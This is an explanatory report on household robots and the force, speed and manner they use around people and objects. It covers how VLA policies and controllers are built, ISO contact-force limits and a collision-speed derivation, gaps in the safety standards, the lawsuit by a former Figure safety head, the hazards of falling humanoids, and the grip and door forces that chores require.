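# How household robots should moderate force and manner around people and objects

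## Household robots and the problem of force and manner

A general-purpose household robot moves around a home and does many different chores on request, such as folding laundry, loading a dishwasher or fetching a drink. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, which are already common, each do one job and have bodies suited only to that job. A general-purpose robot has arms, grippers or hands, cameras and either legs or a wheeled base, and it has to cope with rooms and objects its makers have never seen. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a soft knitted suit, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Memo, from the Californian startup Sunday, has wheels.

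Most chores involve touching things, but the instruction for a chore doesn't specify how to touch them. A robot told to "open the door" could push it gently or shove it so hard that the handle goes into the plaster of the wall behind. Both actions carry out the instruction, but they differ in manner, which here means everything about doing a task that its stated goal leaves open, such as force, speed, noise and distance from people. A person chooses a suitable manner without thinking, from long experience of doors, plaster and sleeping children. A robot can rely only on what its makers built in and what it happened to learn in training.

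### From an instruction to the motors

Two programs turn the spoken words into motor movements. The policy is a learned program that uses what the robot senses to choose its next movements. The controller is a much faster program, usually hand-written, that turns the policy's commands into motor torques (twisting forces). Many of the newest household policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take in camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers make a VLA by further training a model that has already learned from images and text.

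Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, describe one such model, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in April 2025. Its inputs are pictures from the robot's cameras and the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles and the speed of its base. Given "clean the bedroom", the model first puts out a short subtask in words, for instance "pick up the pillow". It then produces target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the base, at a rate of 50 per second. Write *o* for what the robot senses, *ℓ* for the instruction, *s* for the subtask and *a* for the coming movements. The model splits its decision in two:

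π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The factor that produces the movements includes the subtask and the camera images, but not the original instruction. Suppose someone says "open the door quietly, the baby is asleep", and the model shortens this to "open the door". The word "quietly" then never reaches the part of the model that moves the arm. This follows from the design rather than from a measurement, and a subtask that kept the word would avoid the problem.

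The controllers in this system are of a simple and very old type, called PD for proportional-derivative. For each joint they compute

torque = *K* × (target angle − actual angle) − *D* × joint speed

so that *K* works like a spring pulling the joint towards its target and *D* like a shock absorber. No force appears among the policy's commands. Force is what results when something keeps the arm from its target. If the arm resists displacement with 1,000 newtons per metre and the door sticks while the target moves on to a point 3 centimetres further, the hand presses with 30 newtons. At 10 centimetres it presses with 100. Black and colleagues put no collision detection between the model and these controllers, so any gentleness has to come out of the target positions themselves or out of the controller's settings.

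### How a policy learns its movements

The usual raw material is demonstration by teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while it records what its cameras see and how its joints move. The roboticist Benjie Holson gives the recipe in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*: somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to make the demonstrator's movements as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed at that moment and what the instruction was:

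maximise over *θ* the average of log π<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

This formula has no term for success, damage or comfort. The policy learns to copy the demonstrators. This teaches it some good manner, because people who steer a robot through a real kitchen presumably take ordinary care of the kitchen. But the policy can learn only the care that the recordings capture, and they mostly leave out how hard the demonstrator pressed.

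The choice of recordings matters too. For π0.5, Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of mobile robots at work in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other robots, the web and similar sources. For the final phase, they kept only robot episodes that succeeded and stayed below a set length. That filter would keep an episode in which the demonstrator shoved a door open, but might drop one in which the demonstrator eased it open very slowly.

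News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that Sunday first has people do chores in sensor-equipped gloves, which copy the shape of Memo's hands and cost about $200 to make. A fleet of robots on the company's premises then practises, and the model learns from its mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, a robot or a simulated copy of it tries a task many times. Each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training shifts the robot's policy towards whatever earned more. Engineers have used the method mainly for balance and walking, where a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging any hardware. Tesla wants to use it for chores as well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* reports Musk's estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 of the company's Optimus humanoids would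 have to practise to produce enough data.

The door problem is worse when a robot learns from a reward instead of demonstrations. A reward contains only what somebody wrote into it, so it lacks the habits that demonstrators bring. If the reward is 1 when the door is open at the end and 0 otherwise, the push and the slam receive the same reward. If a designer adds a small bonus for finishing early, as is natural with a slow robot, the slam receives more.

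### Force, torque, speed and energy

Engineers measure force in newtons. Holding up a 100-gram object takes about 1 newton. Torque is force times distance from the axis of rotation, so a 10-newton push on a door 80 centimetres from the hinges turns it as well as a 40-newton push at 20 centimetres. This is why door handles sit far from the hinges. Household robots have plenty of strength. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives NEO's maximum lift as 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, which takes about 700 newtons.

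Moving objects also carry energy, which grows with the square of their speed. A 20-kilogram door, 80 centimetres wide, carries about 0.13 joules when its outer edge moves at 0.2 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, ten times as fast, it carries about 13 joules, a hundred times as much. Whatever stops the door has to absorb that energy. If the wall and handle together give way by one centimetre, the average force at the edge is about 13 newtons in the slow case and 1,300 in the fast one.

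Ignoring friction, a steady push of 11 newtons at the door's edge through a quarter turn is enough to reach the fast case. A robot can therefore slam a door without ever pushing hard. Limiting the force of its hand would not prevent this, so force, speed and energy need separate attention.

A robot's body design also affects how safe it is to be near. Holson points out that a humanoid that starts to fall must throw a leg forward very fast to save itself, and the sudden energy of that movement makes it unsafe to stand near. He therefore prefers arms on a wheeled base.

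### Three ways to get the door wrong

A robot may be unable to control its force. If its arm is heavy and stiff, a slight error in its movement can turn into a blow. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Pulkit Agrawal of MIT says the common workaround is to move slowly, as a driver could move a chair with a car if the car crept forward. Quanta Magazine also asked two people who had led work on well-known humanoids, Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or doorway. Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved either.

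A robot may also control its force well enough but fail to detect what the force does. A door that stops halfway may have met a rubber stop, a shoe or a toddler, and each calls for a different response. Cameras help more than most roboticists expected. Holson devised 15 household challenges, some of which he thought would require a sense of touch, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months without force sensing. The robot's wrist cameras show its rubber fingertips bending and bread squashing under the knife, and the model infers the force from that. This method depends on something visibly giving way, so it can fail when a toddler is hidden behind a door or when the robot grips a wine glass, which barely bends before it cracks.

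The remaining failure is that the robot does not know what people want. A robot with a delicate hand and excellent sensing can still open the bedroom door at three in the morning with a clack that wakes the house. The right manner depends on context, and much of that context has nothing to do with the door. Robots already vary their manner with the object. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a one-hour demonstration in which a humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels, handling cardboard boxes quickly and roughly and plastic packages more gently. In that case, however, the robot could tell the right treatment from the parcel itself.

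A large language model could supervise the robot's policy, since its training text includes plenty about sleeping babies. Anthropic has tried language models as supervisors of VLAs on manipulation tasks. Even with the best language models, the pair did somewhat worse than the VLA alone, though these models closed most of the gap and were a net help on tasks the VLA could not do by itself. Those trials were about completing tasks, so they leave open whether supervision would improve the robot's manner.

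These failures are worth distinguishing because fixing one does little to fix the others. A better fingertip sensor will not make the robot quieter at night, and a robot that understands household etiquette perfectly may still have an arm that overshoots by three centimetres.

### What robots can do, and how many are in homes

Rivière and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, graded robots on 14 concrete tasks, six of them household chores. Their scale runs from "early research stage" through "significant limits in lab" and "validated in lab" to pilot and then production deployment.

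| Chore | Grade, February 2026 | What robots had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job, such as loading a dishwasher; no robot did all of it |
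| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | One humanoid poured water on leaves and on the floor |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat and a sandwich, but no pasta or salad |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Three developers had shown robots opening doors, all in research settings, with only hints that the skill carried over to new buildings. Navigation was much more advanced, which Rivière and Denain attribute to the fact that a robot crossing a room has no contact forces to manage. It can be 10 centimetres off as it crosses, but not when it reaches for a glass. The review contains one mature example of careful handling, Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan, which adjusts its grip to fragile goods but works in a zone that people do not enter.

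Household robots have made progress on laundry in the ten months since then. In autumn 2026, Sunday put Memo into 20 homes that it had never seen, with no extra training for any of them. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported on 4 December that the robots did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments over several weeks. No person was steering for 99.8% of the working time. This would probably count as a pilot deployment on Epoch AI's scale. But it covers only one chore, and almost any amount of clumsy pressure will leave a shirt undamaged. In July, News Anyway listed vacuuming, tidying toys, fastening zips and making coffee as skills that Memo was still learning and that Sunday did not yet consider reliable.

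Results worsen quickly once the chores vary. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the model succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The data greatly improved performance, but the robot still left nearly half the tasks unfinished. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids open doors and tidy a bedroom in under two minutes, but the demonstration doesn't show how often they would succeed in an unfamiliar home.

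Of the home humanoids, NEO has had the most publicity, but it is also the one whose status is least clear. 1X (2026) says it sold its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 units, in five days. In April it announced that the first customer shipments were planned for 2026. In November SMARTmania was still writing about the first owners in the future tense. They will get a robot that does basic chores on its own but is blocked from cooking at first. For unfamiliar tasks, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset.

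Remote steering does not guarantee good handling. In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, even though a person controlled it throughout. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain runs it, but NEO's performance that day fits poorly with his view. 1X has since given the robot new hands with touch sensing and force control. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to use these hands for everyday chores.

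Elsewhere, companies are making many robots, but few are in homes. Tesla's Optimus handed out snacks at a conference in November under remote control, and Musk expects deliveries by the end of 2027. Humanoids from LG and Weave Robotics are on sale to early adopters for several thousand dollars, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. In China, PrimeBOT began handing over personal robots on 1 October at about $3,000 each and had built 10,000 by early November. However, the founder of its rival Unitree expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres, according to figures from the consultancy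 IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026).

One argument about where safety research should go is that robot makers must fix ordinary breakages themselves, because nobody will buy a robot that keeps cracking glasses. On this view, outside researchers do better to study robots that score well in evaluations and then cause harm that the evaluations missed. Problems of manner can be of either kind. Owners are likely to notice a cracked glass and complain, but a robot that slams a door open will pass any test that checks only whether the door ended up open.

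## How much contact a person can bear

A household robot will eventually touch the people in the home, such as when handing someone a cup or backing into their shin. To keep that contact harmless, its makers need to know how much force a body can take. Most of their data comes from factories, where lightweight robot arms have worked beside people for about two decades.

### What makes a contact harmful

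The same force can be harmless or painful depending on the area it acts on, so peak force alone is an incomplete measure. If a padded palm of 50 square centimetres presses on someone's chest with 140 newtons, the pressure is just under 3 newtons per square centimetre. If the corner of a metal gripper applies the same force over a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure is 1,400 newtons per square centimetre, five hundred times as much.

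In a collision, soft tissue stops the robot's moving arm by compressing. The more energy the tissue absorbs, the further it compresses and the higher the force rises. If the person is free to move, some of the energy pushes them away instead. Someone pinned against a wall or a worktop can't move away, and the motors may keep pressing after the arm has stopped.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a soft-looking robot can still do harm through high speed, a large effective mass (the mass that the moving arm presents at the point of impact), energy stored in springy parts, or a controller that reacts too aggressively. They add that clamping, sharp tools and heat need their own criteria. A household robot will carry knives and hot pans, so a limit on blunt force covers only some of the ways it could hurt someone.

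### Whose pain the limits describe

The best-known limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization. It lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these values to two German sources. In one, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. The other is an earlier set of recommendations from Germany's accident insurers on forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

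Both concern slow, steady pressure. A collision starts with a brief blow, which tissue tolerates better than steady pressure, so ISO/TS 15066 at least doubles the permitted force for contacts shorter than half a second. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a sustained push and 280 for a brief one.

Setting the limit at pain rather than injury provides a margin of safety, since a push normally hurts before it does damage. But the size of that margin is uncertain for the people likely to spend the most time around a household robot. The Mainz volunteers included no children or frail people. A person with brittle bones may have little room between the first pain and a fracture, and someone with nerve damage may not pull away in time. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, says only that future editions might include more complete numbers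 for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

Newer experiments improve on the Mainz data in other respects. Zanella and colleagues cite some that use real impacts instead of slow presses, and others that distinguish the onset of pain from the most that a person can tolerate. These studies will make the limits more accurate for healthy adults, but they will help less in a household with a toddler, because researchers will not run pain experiments on small children. Limits for small children will probably have to come from indirect evidence, such as accident records.

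Pagliarani and colleagues argue that any claim of safety should specify the intended users, and they give the head of a premature baby as a case that needs its own evidence. They express the room left before a limit as a margin:

ρ = 1 − *F* / *F*<sub>max</sub>

where *F* is the contact force and *F*<sub>max</sub> is the limit for that person and situation. A negative margin means a violation. A sustained push of 100 newtons on the chest leaves a healthy adult with a margin of 0.29. If a frail person's limit were 70 newtons, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the same push would give −0.43. A robot therefore has to know whom it is touching, or else treat everyone as frail.

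### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has very little time to soften a collision once it has begun, so designers want the limit expressed as a maximum speed that they can set beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 contains a simple collision model for this purpose, and Zanella and colleagues derive it step by step.

The model reduces the robot to a single mass, the struck part of the body to another mass, and the tissue between them to a spring of stiffness *k*. The robot arrives at speed *v* while the person stands still. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the person speeds up, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the compression is greatest and the force peaks. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is

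*v*<sub>shared</sub> = *v* × *m*<sub>robot</sub> / (*m*<sub>robot</sub> + *m*<sub>person</sub>)

The two bodies now have less kinetic energy between them than the robot had on arrival. The difference has gone into the spring:

*E* = ½*μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>person</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>robot</sub>

Engineers call *μ* the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores energy *E* = *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two expressions equal, with the force at its limit, gives the maximum speed:

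*v*<sub>max</sub> = *F*<sub>max</sub> / √(*μk*)

Suppose that an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits an adult on the chest. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so *μ* is 8 kilograms. With the brief-contact limit of 280 newtons,

*v*<sub>max</sub> = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

At this speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres and stores about 1.6 joules. The force peaks after roughly 0.03 seconds, so the contact easily counts as brief if the arm then moves away.

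ISO's derivation assumes that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning that robot and person do not rebound and the tissue dissipates all the lost energy. Real collisions usually involve some rebound, so researchers have questioned how cautious the resulting limits are. Zanella and colleagues reply that the same formula follows without this assumption, because any rebound comes after the force has peaked and can't change the peak.

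*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for 12 body regions, and the table below shows eight of them. The last column uses the formula to give the permitted speed for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms under the sustained limit. Permitted speed is proportional to force, so it doubles wherever the doubled limit applies.

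| Body region | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed that reaches the limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Neck | 150 | 50 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.39 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.33 |
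| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.18 |

By ISO's calculation, the lower legs are about as delicate as the skull. A standing person can't pull a leg back from a blow, so ISO counts the whole weight of the body behind it. A household robot is likely to hit a shin first, with its feet or wheeled base. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms. ISO's rule of thumb takes half a robot's moving mass, plus whatever it is carrying, as the effective mass. A walking humanoid of average weight therefore counts as 33 kilograms and reaches even the doubled limit for the lower leg at about 0.22 metres per second, a small fraction of normal walking pace. A humanoid that walks at a useful speed has to avoid shins, because it can't rely on bumping into them gently.

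### Where the model can mislead

The formula permits a robot to hit the neck twice as fast as the chest because the neck has a small effective mass, 1.2 kilograms, and moves out of the way before much force builds up. If the neck can't move because the person is lying on a pillow or leaning against a wall, the permitted speed falls from 0.65 to 0.21 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, so *μ* equals the robot's mass. This lowers the speed that reaches the sustained limit, especially for light parts of the body. For the 10-kilogram robot, that speed falls from 0.68 to 0.16 metres per second for a trapped hand, but only from 0.31 to 0.28 for a trapped chest. ISO/TS 15066 sets different force limits for brief and sustained contact but uses the same masses for both. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend the stricter calculation wherever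 the robot could pin someone.

A robot can also trap someone's fingers in a door without touching the person. The 20-kilogram door described earlier has an effective mass of about 6.7 kilograms at its outer edge. If a robot closes that door on a hand at 0.2 metres per second, and the frame holds the hand in place, the force peaks at about 140 newtons, which is the sustained limit. At 2 metres per second the formula gives 1,400 newtons. Tissue would no longer behave like a simple spring at that force, but the injury would clearly be serious.

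The derivation also leaves out the motors, since it assumes that no outside force acts during the collision. In a real arm, the motors keep pressing towards the target. With the stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre used earlier, a target 14 centimetres beyond the surface of someone's chest is enough to hold the force at the sustained limit. A speed limit doesn't prevent this, so the robot also needs a controller that lets the arm give way, which a later section describes.

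The robot's effective mass is itself hard to pin down, because it depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm is harder to push back along its length than sideways. The more exact formula is

1/*m*<sub>robot</sub> = *u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*

where *u* is the direction of impact, *M* describes the inertia of the arm about its joints, and *J* relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the point that hits. ISO's half-the-mass rule usually gives a higher figure than this and so makes the robot slower than necessary. In some postures, however, it gives a lower figure, and the robot may then move too fast. The exact formula can correct this only if the robot has a good model of its own inertia, which changes whenever it picks something up.

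Contact area is another source of doubt. According to Zanella and colleagues, the listed forces assume a contact area of no more than about one square centimetre, and a robot that touches people over two square centimetres could move twice as fast. This is reasonable for small increases in area but not for large ones, because a broad, flat surface can squeeze a ribcage dangerously while the pressure on the skin stays low. Smaller contact areas are more relevant to homes. When the robot picks up a fork, the contact area may shrink to that of the prongs, and the listed force is then far too high.

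Children raise a further problem. The formula permits a faster robot around a lighter person, because a light body moves away more easily. If the effective mass of the chest falls from 40 to 10 kilograms and nothing else changes, the speed limit rises from 0.63 to 0.79 metres per second. A child's chest is also more pliable than an adult's, and this lower stiffness raises the limit again. In the formula, only a lower force limit could make the robot slow down for a child, and nobody has measured what that limit should be. Children are also shorter, so an arm moving at the height of a kitchen worktop would meet an adult around the waist but a toddler in the face, where the table permits about a third of the speed.

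Finally, *v* is the speed at which robot and person approach each other, not the speed of the robot. A child who runs into a stationary robot at 2 metres per second collides with it at that speed. Zanella and colleagues ask what the robot could do to remain "safe" in that situation. Software that limits the robot's speed does not help, but padding and rounded edges do.

### Which standards apply in a home

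ISO/TS 15066, written for industry, describes four ways for people and robots to share a space: the robot stops when someone enters, a person guides it by hand, it slows down as a person gets closer, or it limits its power and force so that contact is tolerable. The collision formula belongs to the last of these. In 2025 ISO copied the method unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its revised standard for industrial robot installations.

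The 2025 revision also moved away from the term "collaborative robot". Now only an application, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job with particular equipment, can count as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues explain that people had come to believe lightweight arms with rounded edges were safe by design. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a general-purpose household robot, since every new chore is in effect a new application. A factory can assess the risks of its one job before work starts, but nobody will do that each time an owner asks for something different.

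Household robots have their own standard, ISO 13482:2014, which covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. A humanoid that does chores fits best under the first. The standard excludes industrial robots, which come under ISO 10218, so the numerical limits in Annex M do not formally apply to a robot in a kitchen. A manufacturer can still use them, but only by assuming that the residents resemble the healthy adults in the Mainz study.

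ISO 13482 mainly covers hazards to people. "Where appropriate", it also covers domestic animals and property, which ISO defines as "safety-related objects". In principle, this includes a pet cat or a plaster wall, but the standard does not specify how much a robot may dent the wall.

The ISO standard's main gap concerns impacts, such as collisions. According to its scope statement, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. ISO/TS 15066 filled part of that gap two years later, but only for workers.

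The replacement standard will cover service robots in both personal and commercial use, according to ISO's *Robotics*. By mid-2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the main safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology has advanced. The revision fits this pattern, arriving more than a decade after the first edition.

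Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, has criticised the revision. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) summarises his complaint: the revision identifies hazards but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee's own wording is narrower. He says that binding criteria and tests are missing for "the hazards produced by the human-robot relationship", in which the robot changes what people do, and people in turn change what the robot senses and does next.

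The broad version of the complaint goes too far, judging by *Robotics* (2024), a draft that ISO circulated for comment. Its contents list has clauses on collisions and on physical contact between people and robots. Under many hazards, including a robot's autonomous decisions, it lists a clause on "verification and validation", where tests usually appear. The heading doesn't guarantee a demanding test, and the final text may differ. The point about enforcement is also slightly misdirected, because ISO can't enforce anything. Its standards gain legal force when national regulations refer to them.

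The narrow version is harder to answer, and the collision model supports it. When a child runs into a stationary robot, the hazard arises from the relationship between them, so limiting what the robot does can't remove it. Lee also asks whose gait and whose tolerance for risk the standard should treat as normal. Using the model requires that choice too, because somebody has to set the mass, the stiffness and the force limit. The current values describe a healthy adult of 75 kilograms. Lee says that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that draft the standard. ISO's committee does not appear to have replied to him in public.

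### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit has made public one set of alleged impact measurements for a humanoid robot. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

Gruendel's most serious claims concern tests of the company's Figure 02 robot. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, he alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and that its impacts measured twenty times the pain threshold. He estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The suit also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*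 (2025) lists further allegations, including that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head and that staff stood near the robots without barriers or reliable emergency stops.

Reports differ on the depth of the gash in the refrigerator's steel door. Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters of an inch and credits Futurism, but Landymore's article in Futurism gives a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres). VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning* quotes the same smaller figure from the lawsuit. The larger figure is almost certainly a copying error.

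The alleged forces are physically plausible. If the pain threshold was the 130 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the skull, twenty times that is 2,600 newtons. In the collision model, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms would reach this force at about 3.8 metres per second, which is fast but well within a strong motor's ability. This does not show that the tests took place as Gruendel describes or that the robot would ever move that fast in a home. Software can hold a robot below its full power, and the dispute is partly about whether Figure was doing enough to ensure that it did.

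Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court. Gruendel says he received a raise and a positive review only weeks before he lost his job on 2 September 2025, and that the company cited a change in business direction at the time. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, notes that one of the Californian statutes he relies on presumes retaliation when a dismissal follows a safety complaint within 90 days, unless the employer can rebut it. Gruendel could win on that ground without the court deciding how dangerous the robot was. No ruling has appeared in public reports. Figure has since retired most of its Figure 02 robots in favour of a newer model with soft coverings, so even a trial would mainly concern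 an obsolete design.

### Falling

Everything so far concerns a robot that hits someone while under control. A humanoid that loses its balance can hurt people even if its arms stay within every force limit, because gravity rather than the motors supplies the energy.

A falling humanoid releases far more energy than the collision limits allow. Prather and Keller give the average humanoid as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If it topples like a stiff, uniform pole, it releases about 530 joules, and its head reaches the floor at almost 7 metres per second. The chest in the earlier example could store only 1.6 joules before the force reached its limit. A person in the way would take only part of the robot's energy, but even one per cent would be too much. NEO, at 30 kilograms, would release about 250 joules. Its soft suit would spread the blow but could absorb only a small part of that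 energy.

The danger continues after the fall. A 66-kilogram robot weighs about 650 newtons, and a quarter of that weight resting on a person's chest exceeds the sustained limit. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap whatever is underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. They also note that nearly all current humanoids have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

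Cutting the power, the standard remedy for a malfunctioning machine, is also less safe when the machine has to balance. An arm on a fixed base generally becomes safe, or at least still, without power, but a robot that stays upright by constant adjustment collapses. If the power stays on, the robot can try to regain its balance, but the sudden recovery step can hit someone too, which is why Holson prefers a wheeled base. A wide, heavy base removes most of the problem, but a robot built this way can't climb stairs.

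Prather and Keller, who wrote for a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, say that most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. They call stability the critical bottleneck and want agreed measures of how well a robot keeps its balance. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does have headings on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. By 2025 an ISO working group had also begun drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, but it would not cover a humanoid in a living room.

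## How much force doors, drawers and household objects need

The limits for people are all maximums, so a robot could meet them by barely touching anything. Handling household objects also takes a minimum force. A drawer stays shut if the robot pulls too weakly, and a glass slides out of a grip that is too loose. The right force is enough to do the task but not so much that something breaks or someone gets hurt. Both the minimum and the maximum vary between objects that look alike, so a robot can't memorise one force for each kind of object.

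### Holding a glass

Suppose a robot holds a 0.3-kilogram glass between two fingers that press from opposite sides. Gravity pulls the glass down with 0.3 × 9.81 = 2.9 newtons, and only friction at the fingertips holds it up. Each finger can supply friction of at most *μN*, where *N* is the grip force and *μ* is the friction coefficient, which describes how well the two surfaces hold each other. The glass stays in place as long as

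2*μN* ≥ *mg*, which gives *N*<sub>min</sub> = *mg* / 2*μ*

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press on the empty glass with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it. Adding a quarter of a litre of water raises this to 5.4 newtons. If soap lowers the coefficient to 0.2, even the empty glass needs 7.4 newtons per finger. A camera can detect the water but may well miss the soap. Accelerating the glass upward at 3 metres per second squared increases the required force by another 30%.

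No equally simple formula gives the maximum force an object can take without damage. For a glass, that limit depends on the thickness of its wall, the area of contact and any existing scratches. A sturdy tumbler can withstand much more force than the robot needs to hold it, so the robot can grip it well above the minimum. A thin plastic cup full of water allows a much smaller margin, and if it is also slippery, the grip needed to hold it may crush it. The robot then needs to carry the cup another way, such as by supporting it from below.

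### Moving a door

Each part of a swinging door moves at a speed proportional to its distance from the hinges. For a uniform door of mass *m* and width *w* whose outer edge moves at speed *v*, the kinetic energy is

*E* = ∫₀<sup>*w*</sup> ½ (*m*/*w*) (*vx*/*w*)² d*x* = ½ (*m*/3) *v*²

At its edge, a door behaves like an object with a third of its mass, which is why the earlier calculation used 6.7 kilograms for a 20-kilogram door. Such a door carries about 3.3 joules when its edge moves at 1 metre per second and 0.2 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The energy at a given edge speed doesn't depend on the door's width, but the effective mass depends on where the robot pushes. At a distance *r* from the hinges, it is *mw*²/3*r*², where *m* is the door's mass and *w* is its width. For a door 80 centimetres wide, that is 8.7 kilograms at a handle 70 centimetres from the hinges, and 107 kilograms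 at a point 20 centimetres from them.

A door with good hinges and no latch needs almost no force to open, since any push will open it eventually. The upper limit is on how fast the door swings rather than how hard the robot pushes.

### Why the force peaks and then falls

Most household doors and drawers have something that keeps them shut. Refrigerators have a magnetic seal, kitchen cabinets often have a spring in the hinge, and many drawers rest in a small notch in their slides called a detent. These devices resist strongly over the first few millimetres or degrees and hardly at all afterwards. A door closer resists throughout the swing and pushes the door back once the robot lets go. If a door has a latch with a bolt, the robot must turn the handle, because no reasonable push will open it. A later section covers how to notice that a door is locked or blocked.

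A sharp drop in resistance is how a careful-looking push turns into a slam. Suppose the 20-kilogram door sticks until the push at its edge reaches 25 newtons, and then needs only 3 newtons to keep moving. If the robot goes on pushing with 25, the surplus of 22 newtons all goes into speed. The edge passes 0.25 metres per second after less than a centimetre, or 0.08 seconds. It reaches 1 metre per second after 15 centimetres, or 0.3 seconds. In general, the energy that the door gains is the surplus force added up along its path:

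*E* = ∫ (*F* − *F*<sub>needed</sub>) d*s*

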